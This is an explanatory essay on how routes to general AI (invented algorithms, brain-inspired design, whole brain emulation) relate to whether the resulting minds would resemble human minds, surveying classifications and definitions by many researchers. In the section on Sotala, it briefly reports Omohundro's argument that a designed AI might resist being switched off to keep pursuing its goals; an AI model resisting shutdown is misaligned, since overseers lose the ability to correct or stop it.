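# Routes to general AI: de novo design, neuroscience-based design and whole brain emulation

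## The three routes and where their names come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of domains, including ones new to it. Writers commonly distinguish three ways to build it. In *de novo* (Latin for "anew") AGI, programmers invent the algorithms themselves. In neuroscience-based AGI, they borrow some of the brain's principles or architecture without copying any one brain. In whole brain emulation (WBE), they scan a particular brain and run a detailed software model of it. When the brain is a person's, people also call the running model an upload.

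The classification carries a natural but possibly wrong expectation about the systems each route would produce. An upload should be much like the person it came from, while an invented mind could be unlike anyone. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, writes that AGI may "have little or no resemblance to the human psyche". The usual names make this expectation hard to check because several of them describe both how a system came about and what it is like.

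### What counts as AGI

Two people independently came up with the term "artificial general intelligence". According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the term, "artificial intelligence" had by about 2000 come to cover chess programs and spam filters. In 2001 a group of researchers planned a book on the field's original ambition and wanted a different title. They rejected "Real AI" and also disliked "Synthetic Intelligence". Shane Legg, a recent master's graduate who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the group settled on it in 2002. Around 2005 the physicist Mark Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion that he had used the phrase in a 1997 article on automated arms production and the risks of new technology. Almost nobody had noticed his earlier use of it.

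Researchers settled on the term AGI without agreeing on a definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several definitions in current use. One is a system that can do "most economically valuable work" at human level or above. Another, common in expert surveys under the name high-level machine intelligence, is a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A psychometric approach divides general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also tests cognitive abilities. It compares systems with what well-educated individuals can commonly do, not with the combined knowledge of all such people, and it leaves out motor skills and economic effects.

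The matter is still unsettled. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

The disagreement over these definitions matters less to the question of likeness than it might seem, because they all measure what a system can achieve. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes "human-level" systems, which think as well as people do, from "human-like" systems, which think in the way people do. A system can be either without being the other. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) measures AI against human cognition but still expects AI systems to have cognitive processes that people lack. The definitions do imply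 some likeness. A machine that could fill most human professions would have to teach pupils and calm patients, which requires acting in recognisably human ways at least some of the time. But this likeness covers only what people do well, not whether the machine would make their mistakes or want what they want.

### What the builder does

The clearest definitions of the three routes come from Eth (2017), *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, which distinguishes them by the work involved. For de novo AGI, programmers conceive algorithms that yield intelligence, and they mainly need computing hardware and AI research. For what Eth calls neuromorphic AGI, researchers study the human brain and adopt certain key features of its architecture, so they need hardware and neuroscience. For WBE, they scan a particular human's brain, translate the scan into a model and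 run the model on a computer. This also requires hardware and neuroscience, as well as, in Eth's view, probes small enough to record what happens inside living synapses.

Neuroscience-based design depends on understanding how the brain works well enough to build a different system on the same principles. Whole brain emulation needs measurements detailed enough to copy the brain, even if no one understands what each part is for. Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist at University College London and later Legg's co-founder at DeepMind, pursued neuroscience-based design. The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) reports his plan to find the algorithms the brain uses, for instance to get from seeing an image to having a concept, and build them into an AGI. The AGI would not need to reproduce the brain's spiking neurons or chemistry. Silicon has different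 constraints, so the machine might carry out the same algorithms in a completely different way.

Emulation relies on the second sort. In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, published a roadmap for WBE by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Its working hypothesis is that an emulator needs only a database of all the relevant low-level facts about a brain, plus the local rules by which the brain's state changes from moment to moment. Builders could then succeed without knowing why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that builders would still need enough theory to know which data matter and to test whether the model works.

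The roadmap also says what makes a model an emulation and not merely a simulation, and it gives a formal version. Let a system have an internal state $x(t)$ that changes by a rule $f$ under inputs $I$, and let a second rule $g$ turn the state into outputs:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

Another system, with state $X$ and rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the original if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the original only if $F = f$ also holds, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. An emulation therefore reproduces the original's internal steps as well as its results. This definition is too strict for brains, which probably contain chaotic dynamics, so even the smallest initial difference would make a copy diverge from its original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest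 requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

### How the names arose

The three-way division grew out of a two-way one. Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, an account of a conference on the future of AI, sorted the speakers into a "synthetic approach", with Juergen Schmidhuber, Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel, and "brain emulation", with Sandberg, David Chalmers and Ray Kurzweil. The second group was an odd one, because Kurzweil expected advances in brain science to show how the brain works, while Sandberg's roadmap was designed to need little of that knowledge. Hassabis's plan fits neither heading.

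A middle category appears in a poll of January 2011. The Future of Humanity Institute had gathered researchers in Oxford for a day on the future of machine intelligence. The programme included Hassabis on combining neuroscience with machine learning to build AGI and, straight afterwards, the neuroscientist Randal Koene on "substrate independent minds". The organisers handed out a questionnaire, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, wrote up the replies. One item asked how similar the first human-level machine intelligence would be to the human brain, and offered three answers to circle:

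- "Extremely close to biology", with whole brain emulation or uploading in brackets
- "Substantially inspired by biology"
- "Completely artificial", with the gloss that "human brains and artificial brains are related as birds are to planes"

The replies split almost evenly. In reporting them, Sandberg and Bostrom renamed the last answer "entirely de novo AGI".

This item has a flaw that recurs in much of the later literature. The question is about how the machine turns out, but the answers are mostly ways of making it. A respondent who expected programmers to invent a machine from scratch that would still end up working much like a brain had no suitable answer to choose.

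Authors use the terms for the copying route differently. In the usage that *The future cometh* (2011) attributes to Koene's field, a substrate-independent mind is one whose functions can run on something other than the biological brain, mind uploading is the process of moving a mind there, and whole brain emulation is one way to do it. Most other authors treat "upload" and "whole brain emulation" as near synonyms when the brain is human.

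Sotala and Eth disagree about whether uploads count as AGI. Sotala (2012) treated uploads and AGI as two types of digital mind, the first a close replica of an existing human mind and the second something that people might build on "computer science principles". Eth (2017) counted WBE as one of three kinds of AGI. The claim "AGI may not resemble us" therefore covers different machines under each definition, and under Eth's it would have to cover a faithful copy of somebody's brain.

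The meaning of "de novo" also varies. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), used "de novo AI" for every kind of general AI except whole brain emulation. They included connectionist work, which models cognition with networks of simple units loosely based on neurons. Eth's "de novo AGI" is narrower, because Eth puts designs that borrow from the brain in a separate class. Readers had already distinguished "neuromorphic AI", WBE and "de novo AI" in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong forum discussion about a workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit.

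| Source | Invented algorithms | Features borrowed from the brain | Copy of a particular brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | synthetic approach | no separate name | brain emulation |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | completely artificial; entirely de novo AGI | substantially inspired by biology | extremely close to biology |
| Sotala, 2012 | AGI | no separate name | upload |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | de novo AI | de novo AI | whole brain emulation |
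| Eth, 2017 | de novo AGI | neuromorphic AGI | whole brain emulation |

From here on, "de novo AGI" has Eth's narrow meaning: AGI whose algorithms people invented and did not take from the brain. The broad meaning also includes Hassabis's brain-derived algorithms. Using it would undermine any test of Sotala's claim, because it would be no surprise to find that AGI in this broader class sometimes resembles the human mind.

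Eth's word for the middle route, "neuromorphic", is less helpful. Engineers use it for computer chips that imitate neurons, and such a chip could run an algorithm invented from scratch as well as one borrowed from the brain. The Kurzweil Library also applied the word to IBM's SyNAPSE and the Swiss Blue Brain project, which it counted as whole brain emulation. "Neuroscience-based AGI" avoids both confusions. Some cases are borderline whatever the names. Eth mentions a simulation of a generic human brain, copied from no one in particular, which falls somewhere between neuroscience-based AGI and emulation.

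### Route and resemblance

The route describes a system's origin, while resemblance is a property of the finished system that an investigator could in principle measure without knowing who built it or how. There are several kinds of resemblance.

Structural resemblance is similarity in architecture and in physical or computational parts, as between two pendulum clocks. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch lack it even though both tell the time. Representational resemblance is similarity in the concepts and internal codes a system uses, as when two children sorting toy animals both think of the whale as belonging with the cow rather than the shark. Behavioural resemblance is similarity in what a system does, including its errors, as when two students give the same wrong answers on an exam. Motivational resemblance is similarity in goals, drives and feelings, or in whatever plays their part.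 A dog and a toddler who both go to the kitchen because they are hungry resemble each other in this way, but a plumber who goes there to fix the sink has a different motive.

A system can resemble a person in behaviour without resembling them in structure. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) imagine a large language model (a network trained to predict text) that has learned from one person's diary. It might reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none. The diary model resembles the diarist a good deal in behaviour but hardly at all in structure. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Schons makes a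 similar point about language models in general, saying that they count "in a sense" as brain simulators because they replicate some human behaviour on a different architecture.

Claims in this area can concern different kinds of similarity to the brain. The comparison of birds and planes is mainly structural. A plane flies without feathers or flapping, but the comparison doesn't rule out an artificial brain that behaves like a human one. Sotala's word "psyche" refers more to thoughts and motives than to wiring. Eth compares the safety of the routes by placing them along a single line of similarity to the brain, but the argument for the safety of uploads depends on a similarity in motivation, because it assumes that uploads would inherit compassion and other human values.

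For WBE, the route predicts resemblance to the brain partly by definition. A model that failed to reproduce the brain's internal dynamics would not be an emulation, so a successful emulation resembles the brain structurally at the chosen level of detail. It remains open whether anyone can build one and how far it would resemble the brain in other ways. The definitions of the other two routes guarantee far less. A programmer who has never read any neuroscience may find a solution that the brain also uses, and a team that begins with the brain may keep so little of it that the product differs from it in every way that matters. The route may also predict some kinds of resemblance better than others, so knowing how people made a system could tell us a fair amount about its parts but very little about its aims.

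## Other classifications, and systems that are hard to place

Eth divides general AI into three routes. Other writers use different categories, mostly because they have another purpose, such as predicting a machine's values or deciding which research deserves more money. Some systems fit badly into all of these schemes. The most important example is large language models, the most widely used AI of the 2020s.

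### Sorting by values, transparency and method

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses two classifications in *The Singularity*. To argue that people could build human-level AI, he lists several methods: emulating a brain neuron by neuron, evolving a population of programs through variation and selection, writing the program directly, or creating a learning algorithm and exposing it to the right environment. He doubts that direct programming will be the method that works. Later, when he discusses what such systems would value, he uses only two classes. He counts emulations of humans and extended humans, such as people with brain implants, as human-based AI, and classes all other systems as non-human-based AI.

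Chalmers makes the second division because an emulation would probably start with the basic values of the person it came from, faults included, while designers would have to give any other system its values. If they program it directly, they may be able to specify its goals, for example as a utility function, which scores outcomes by how desirable they are. If it learns or evolves, they control only the starting state, the algorithm and the process, and can at best reward or select the behaviour they like. Evolution worries Chalmers most, because systems that evolved by maximising their own reproduction are unlikely to defer to another species. The label "non-human-based" therefore groups together systems whose motivations are likely to differ depending on which of his listed methods produced them.

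Neuroscience-based AGI has no clear place in Chalmers's division between human-based and non-human-based AI. A machine that uses the principles of the cortex is neither an extended human nor an emulation, so strictly it is non-human-based, even if its makers borrowed heavily from the brain. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) equates non-human-based AI with "de novo AI" in the broad sense. But it excludes from that category AI "based on the human mind", such as whole brain emulation, and that phrase could easily be read to include Hassabis's brain-derived algorithms.

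Muehlhauser and Salamon had earlier tried a different scheme in *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, which they put online for comment. They named four types of "digital intelligence":

- Transparent AI, whose code programmers write explicitly and largely understand
- Opaque AI, which its creators do not understand in this way, perhaps because different teams wrote its modules
- Whole brain emulation
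- Hybrids of any two or three of the others

Readers objected that the types overlap. One pointed out that emulation is a way of making a system, whereas transparency is a property of the finished system and comes in degrees. An emulation would be very opaque, at least at first. Another compared the scheme to dividing the higher animals into mammals, birds with light feathers and birds with dark feathers.

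I think the readers' objection is right, and that opacity also doesn't indicate whether a system resembles a brain. A system might be opaque because it works like a brain or because it works like nothing anyone has seen before. The hybrids are a better contribution. One commenter imagined connecting an emulated parakeet to Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, and using the result as a receptionist. None of Eth's routes fully describes such a machine, because it would be partly copied from a brain and partly designed.

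In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune classifies routes to general AI mainly by how much of the design people do by hand. On the "manual" path, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then have to work out how to combine them. On the other main path, they write an "AI-generating algorithm" that searches for good architectures, learning rules and training environments by itself. Clune's case for the second path rests partly on the history of computer vision. Programmers first tried to write whole vision systems. They then designed features such as edge detectors and left a learning algorithm to combine them. From about 2012, they trained entire systems from data, with better results.

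Clune's paper also describes a third path, the "mimic" path, whose followers try to recreate an animal brain in as much detail as possible, as the Blue Brain project did. Clune doubts that they will reach general AI first, because they would simulate a column of cortex in all its computationally demanding biological complexity even if an ordinary neural network could do everything the column does.

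Clune counts borrowing general principles from neuroscience as manual work, so his scheme doesn't separate de novo from neuroscience-based AGI as Eth's does. Unlike Eth, he distinguishes designs that people invent from designs that an algorithm finds. This distinction could affect how closely an AI's mind resembles a human one. Clune expects AI-generating algorithms to produce a much wider range of minds, some of them alien to us, because human imagination limits what people design by hand.

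Researchers would still choose the components the search starts with. These might include "neuromodulatory" units, an idea taken from the brain, which change how fast other connections learn. Researchers might also let the system use the internet to generate its training tasks, which Clune thinks could make the resulting AI better at communicating with people. An AI whose design nobody planned could therefore have brain-inspired parts and have learned from human culture. Clune admits that it will often be hard to say which path a project belongs to.

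### Sorting by what the builders want to reproduce

Pei Wang, a computer scientist who has worked on AGI since before the term was common, starts from the builders' aims. Every AGI project takes some inspiration from human intelligence, according to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, but projects differ in which aspect of it they try to reproduce:

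- Structure: builders simulate the brain's structure as faithfully as they can. Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), a model of the neocortex, is an example.
- Behaviour: they want the machine to act as a person would. Wang's examples are the Turing test and ChatGPT.
- Capability: they want it to solve practical problems that only people could solve before, as with the Go program AlphaGo.
- Function: they reproduce a set of cognitive functions, such as memory and planning, and make them work together, as in the cognitive architecture Soar.
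- Principle: they look for general rules of rational or optimal conduct and build a system that follows them. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, belongs here.

The list is ordered from the most specific description of human intelligence to the most general. Wang warns that the best way to achieve one aim usually works poorly for another.

This scheme comes closer than the others to addressing likeness, because its first two aims amount to structural and behavioural resemblance. None of the five aims is motivational resemblance. Someone could fully achieve any of them, except perhaps a very faithful copy of a brain's structure, without knowing whether the machine wants what people want. An aim is also a poor guide to the result. Even as a statement of aims, placing ChatGPT under "behaviour" is debatable, because OpenAI, in a description of GPT-4 that Wang quotes, stresses its performance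 on professional and academic tests, which belongs under "capability".

Some classifications of AI don't mention the brain. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, divides the tools into search, which constructs a solution within given rules, and approximation, which adjusts a model until its outputs fit the data. AlphaGo combines them. Bennett also distinguishes approaches by what their builders maximise. Makers of language models have mostly maximised scale, meaning data, computing power and model size. AIXI favours the simplest explanation of what it observes. Bennett prefers the loosest constraints on a system's behaviour that still get the task done. An engineer might learn more from this classification than from Eth's, but it leaves out where the ideas and the data came from.

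### Definitions that ignore the route

Definitions of AGI by capability deliberately leave out the route to it. In the best known, from Google DeepMind, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by performance and generality. *Do we already have AGI?* (Todd) explains that a "competent" AGI must beat the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as planning and self-evaluation. An "expert" AGI must beat nine in ten skilled people.

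According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Morris and her co-authors chose to judge capabilities rather than processes because they thought researchers had too little insight into how many AI systems work. They allowed that better insight might one day justify a definition that includes processes. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Morris says that whether these systems replicate anything humanlike is an important scientific question, though the levels are not meant to answer it.

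The table of levels reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) classifies systems by how well and how broadly they perform, regardless of how they work. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaGo share a cell, "Virtuoso Narrow AI", for systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults in a clearly defined task. Deep Blue won by searching through chess positions, while AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that had learned to evaluate the game. Similarly, an emulation of an accountant's brain and a program designed from scratch would share a level if they had equal skills. Critics of the scheme have mostly objected to other aspects of it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose work *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, object to the sharp division between narrow and general systems and propose five levels of generality, but their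 levels also depend on how many tasks a system has mastered.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is a less pure case because it bases its standard on a theory from psychology, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. For over a century psychologists have given people many tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities that explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others. One version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out, Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They build ten equally weighted domains from the rest. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

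This measure makes some human likeness part of the definition. A machine gets no credit for an ability that people lack, however useful, and it cannot score 100% without the full set of human abilities. But that set reflects how abilities vary among people, and Chalmers had noted that abilities which go together in humans might not do so in artificial systems. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage.

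The tests also partly constrain how a machine gets its results. Hendrycks and colleagues try to test narrow abilities separately, so that a strength in one cannot hide a weakness in another. A program that rereads the whole record of a conversation before every reply may seem to remember it, but a well-designed memory test would show that it has stored nothing. A machine could still pass all the tests by means no human brain uses, or perform the tasks only when asked. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the definition for not specifying whether performance on request is enough, or whether an AGI must also act on its own initiative.

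DeepMind's more recent framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, is mixed in the same way. It takes its ten faculties from psychology and neuroscience, and it proposes comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. But it assesses what a system accomplishes, regardless of mechanism, and excludes what it calls propensities, such as willingness to take risks and alignment with human values. A high score would therefore not show whether a system's motivations resemble those of people.

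Some researchers prefer to define AGI by its inner workings. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* bases an AGI's level on how many of five components inspired by human cognition it has. These include "core directives" (basic drives comparable to self-preservation) and mental frameworks that change with experience. This definition requires far more structural similarity to human cognition than Morris's levels do, but it applies to the finished machine, regardless of how people made it.

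### Why language models fit badly

Most current large language models use the transformer architecture. Its central operation, attention, calculates how much weight to give each piece of the preceding text when predicting the next one. The term "attention" comes from psychology, but engineers developed the operation to improve machine translation. Clune also lists attention among the building blocks of the manual path. On this evidence, a language model is a de novo system.

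A transformer is a neural network, and neural networks descend from simplified mathematical models of nerve cells, so it does draw on neuroscience. Whether that makes it neuroscience-based depends on how the class is defined. If any use of artificial neurons is enough, nearly all of modern machine learning belongs in that class and very little is left in the de novo one. A narrower definition has to specify how much a design must take from the brain, and Eth's phrase "certain key features" of the brain's architecture doesn't do that. I would put language models on the de novo side, because so little of what distinguishes a transformer from other neural networks came from studying brains, but the boundary is a matter of judgement.

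Trained models are also hard to classify by transparency. Engineers write the training program and can read every line of it, but they do not write what the model learns. Training determines that by adjusting an enormous number of connection strengths (175 billion in GPT-3, a model from 2020), and nobody can simply read what the model has learned from those numbers.

Training data is the hardest thing to fit into these classifications. A language model learns mainly from text that people wrote, and developers then usually train it further on examples and ratings from people and on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model still isn't human-based in Chalmers's sense, because it is neither an extended person nor an emulation of one. But the text records what people know, how they argue and what they say they want, so the model draws on a good deal of human material even though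 people invented its algorithms.

This matters for any test of Sotala's claim. If a language model turned out to think very much as people do, the reason could be that even de novo systems end up resembling us. It could also be that the model learned from human text, and that the same architecture without that text would have produced something quite alien. The label "de novo" doesn't help decide between these explanations, because it describes only the architecture, not the training data.

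### Three questions in place of one label

A more useful description of a system's origin answers three separate questions.

1. Where did the architecture come from? People may have invented the parts and learning rules, borrowed them from research on brains, found them with a search algorithm, or measured them in a scan.
2. Where did the training signal come from? This means the information that shapes the system after its construction, such as human text, people's ratings, sensor readings, or the results of games it plays against itself.
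3. How much of a particular brain did the builders copy? For most AI the answer is nothing. For an emulation it could range from the wiring alone to the detailed properties of every cell.

The answers can largely vary independently. Engineers could train the same transformer on novels or on chess games that a program had played against itself, and only the second answer would change. Researchers can therefore compare systems that differ in only one answer. If only the training signal differs, a difference in how human the systems seem probably comes from that signal. A typical "de novo" system and a typical "neuroscience-based" one are likely to differ in several ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show which difference is responsible.

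Five very different cases show how to apply the questions. Some are far from general intelligence, but only their origins matter here. AIXI is an ideal agent that favours simple explanations of its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned board games from the rules alone. The other cases are a current language model, HTM, which is an architecture modelled on the brain, and an emulation of a fruit fly's brain.

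| System | Source of the architecture | Source of the training signal | Copied from a particular brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Mathematical theories of prediction and decision | Observations and rewards from any environment | Nothing |
| AlphaZero | Engineers, who combined a neural network with search | Results of games against itself | Nothing |
| Current LLM | Engineers, with a distant debt to neuroscience | Mostly text by people, then ratings and automatic checks | Nothing |
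| HTM | Research on the neocortex | Whatever data its users supply | Nothing |
| Fly-brain emulation | A scan of a fly's brain, plus general rules for neurons | Little or none after the scan; evolution and the fly's life had already shaped the wiring | The wiring, and possibly more |

AIXI is the purest de novo design of the five, but other schemes place it in different categories. Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft gives it as an example of transparent AI, while Clune suggests that something like it could replace the learned architecture and learning rules on the AI-generating path. No one can run AIXI, because the calculation it requires is uncomputable. Its mathematics also does not fix the environment, so a workable approximation could learn from a simulated physics laboratory or from an archive of human letters, and the second answer in the table would be different in each case.

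The second question also separates systems that Eth's scheme groups together as de novo, such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games and then improved by playing itself, whereas AlphaZero had no human games to learn from. Comparing the two reveals more about what human examples contribute to a machine's style of play than their shared label does.

HTM is the clearest case of neuroscience-based design in the table. Its developers describe their learning algorithm as a realistic model of a layer of cells in the neocortex. In the project description that Wang quotes, they also say that the neocortex has structure at birth but virtually no knowledge. If so, a builder who copies the structure still needs a source of knowledge. An HTM system that had processed only electricity-meter readings would have a brain-like architecture but no evident reason to share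 any human concept.

The fly is the only case with an entry other than "nothing" in the last column, and the only one for which "human-based" is plainly wrong. A perfect emulation of a fly would have only as much in common with people as a fly does. The answer to the third question is also a matter of degree. A connectome, a map of neurons and their connections, does not by itself show how strongly each cell responds to its inputs. Where modellers fill that gap with general rules about neurons, that part of the emulation comes from neuroscience and is not copied from the individual fly.

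Each part of a composite machine has to be classified separately. In the parakeet receptionist, the bird's architecture would come from a scan and Watson's from engineers. Most of the machine's knowledge of the visitors' language would come from text written by people, though its temperament might still come from the parakeet.

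## Arguments that a de novo mind need not resemble ours

In the introduction to a paper on the advantages that digital minds might have over people, Sotala remarks that AGI may bear little or no resemblance to the human psyche. The reasons are scattered through the rest of the paper. Together they make the argument that someone who invents a mind can leave out much of what someone copying a brain has to keep.

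### What an inventor can leave out

An emulation has to reproduce every detail of the brain that matters to how it works, but Sotala points out that AGI designers can use any algorithm that does the job, whether or not it is biologically plausible. They might have good reason to depart from the brain, because evolution fitted it to the limits of living tissue. For example, a neuron can signal at most some hundreds of times a second, so a brain that has to react within a second cannot rely on a calculation of a million sequential steps. A computer chip can finish one in a few milliseconds, so an algorithm that suits the chip could look very different from anything in a brain.

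Sotala infers that a designed mind may need much less computing power than an upload. The estimates are in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), a standard measure of how much arithmetic a computer does. For an upload running at the speed of the original person, Sotala takes a range of 10^18 to 10^25 from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. For a mind in general, Sotala cites an estimate of 10^14 that Bostrom made in 1997 and one of 10^11 that the roboticist Hans Moravec made in 1998. The smallest and largest gaps between the two sets of figures are

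$$\frac{10^{18}}{10^{14}} = 10^{4}, \qquad \frac{10^{25}}{10^{11}} = 10^{14},$$

so an upload would need between ten thousand and a hundred trillion times as much computing power. These numbers are very rough. Some of Sotala's sources counted computer instructions instead of arithmetic operations, and Sotala converted them with a rule of thumb while warning that no reliable conversion exists.

The gap is also weaker evidence than it seems about whether a de novo mind would resemble ours. Moravec reached the low figure by estimating the computing needed to match the human retina and scaling that up to the whole brain. The figure is therefore for an efficiently programmed version of the brain's own work, not for an alien way of thinking. An emulation may have to simulate a great deal of chemistry that contributes nothing to thought. A designer who left out that chemistry could need ten thousand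 times less computing and still build a machine that thinks much as people do.

Sotala's suggestions about motives are closer to what "psyche" means. People get bored, tired and burnt out, but an AGI "might not need to have boredom built into it". An upload would start out with boredom, but its operators could save a copy while it was rested and go back to that copy whenever it tired, or they could edit out the neural effects of boredom altogether. An upload could therefore become less human over time, so even emulation determines only what a mind is like at the start.

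Sotala calls self-interest a natural consequence of evolution, since animals that look after themselves live long enough to breed, and suggests that designers could make minds without it. Many identical copies of such a mind might share one set of goals and cooperate perfectly, with none of them minding its own deletion. But Sotala also accepts the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any intelligent agent has a reason to preserve itself, because it can't work towards its goals once it stops existing. A designed mind with no fear of death might therefore resist being switched off much as a frightened person would, but in order to keep pursuing its goals.

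Whether an invented mind would share human errors of reasoning depends on where those errors come from. Some come from mental shortcuts. For example, when asked how much a company will have grown in five years, people tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. More intelligent people are less prone to some major biases, such as overconfidence, and Sotala takes this as a sign that limited computing capacity causes at least part of the problem. A machine with limits of its own might take similar shortcuts. Other errors may have social origins. People perhaps evolved to overrate their chances of success because confidence attracts allies. An invented mind without that evolutionary history is less likely to share those errors, unless it picks them up from its training data, as a language model might.

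Designers could also give a mind abilities that people lack. Sotala borrows the idea of a "codic cortex", a sense for computer code, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People immediately see a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light. A mind with a codic cortex would just as immediately recognize two differently written programs for the same calculation as the same piece of code. Some of its basic concepts would have no human counterpart.

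Sotala qualifies nearly all of these claims with "may", "might" or "could". A designer could leave boredom out, but every actual designer might still include it, on purpose or by accident. Boredom might even be useful, since it stops a learner from repeating an activity it can learn nothing more from. Sotala has shown that the definition of a de novo mind doesn't require resemblance to people, but not that resemblance is unlikely.

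### Birds, planes and a chess computer

The comparison with birds and planes in the 2011 Oxford questionnaire is also an argument that a de novo mind need not resemble ours. Animals were once the only examples of powered flight, but planes fly without feathers or flapping wings. Similarly, general intelligence may not require a human psyche, even though human minds are its only long-standing example.

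This is a good argument that a mind unlike ours is possible, but it has two weaknesses as a guide to what engineers will build. Planes and birds both stay up because their wings push air downwards, so they are less different than the slogan suggests. Engineers also wanted planes to do only a small part of what birds do. An airliner can't land on a twig, catch insects or raise chicks, and a machine that matched a swallow at everything it does would probably have to be much more like one. AGI, by definition, has to match people across a wide range of tasks, so it is more like the mechanical swallow than the airliner.

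Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, applied the comparison to language models in October 2025. In an essay that MarketNews reposted, he calls these models "ghosts", imperfect statistical replicas distilled from human documents. Karpathy says that further training might gradually make the ghosts more like animals, or that they might diverge further and end up permanently different from animals, as planes are from birds, but still enormously useful.

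Chess provides an example from AI itself. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls that in 1989 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, said no machine would ever beat him. In February 1996 he lost a game to an early version of IBM's Deep Blue, which offered him a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Kasparov had believed that computers could not see the long-term effects of a change in pawn structure. Deep Blue had no feel for pawn structure and no passion for chess. It found the move by searching a vast number of continuations and scoring the resulting positions with a fairly simple formula. Kasparov won that match but lost the rematch a year later.

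Deep Blue therefore resembled a person only in its behaviour. Later chess programs show that designers can have less freedom as standards rise. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the best current chess programs, such as Stockfish, combine search with a neural network that quickly evaluates positions, and that they play worse without the network. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without anything like his intuition, but something like it helped later programs play even better.

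### The space of possible minds

A more general version of the argument is that human minds make up a small part of all the minds there could be. The phrase "space of possible minds" comes from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman, who published a paper on its structure in 1984. Sloman expected explorers to find "a very richly structured space" with "not two but many extremes" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022), ranging from thermostats through bacteria to much more elaborate systems. He thought it fruitless to divide the world into things with minds and things without, and wanted researchers to compare systems in detail.

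Such comparisons might separate features that always occur together in people. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) imagines an AI that is aware of its surroundings and understands them but feels no emotion and cannot suffer. No one has met a healthy human like that, but this may only reflect the way humans are built.

Sloman aimed to map the space of possible minds, and Yudkowsky used its size as an argument in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008; draft 2006). The argument begins with why people are so alike. Suppose a complex biological adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently. Then only one individual in 2^10, or 1,024, has the complete set, so natural selection can barely act on the adaptation. Complex machinery can evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if nearly every member already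 has the parts. This is why people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise. Individuals still differ in minor ways, just as robins all have wings but some have smoother feathers than others.

None of this applies to AI designs, which don't have to interbreed. On Yudkowsky's map of mind design space, all humans fit into a tiny circle, inside a slightly larger one for all life on Earth, and the rest of the map is open to other minds. Two AI designs could have less in common than a person has with a petunia. Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning", meaning that asking what a person would do in an AI's place is not a valid way to predict what the AI will do. Bostrom adds that an AI's motives can be far less human than a space alien's, because an alien would presumably have evolved and so might know something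 like hunger or fear.

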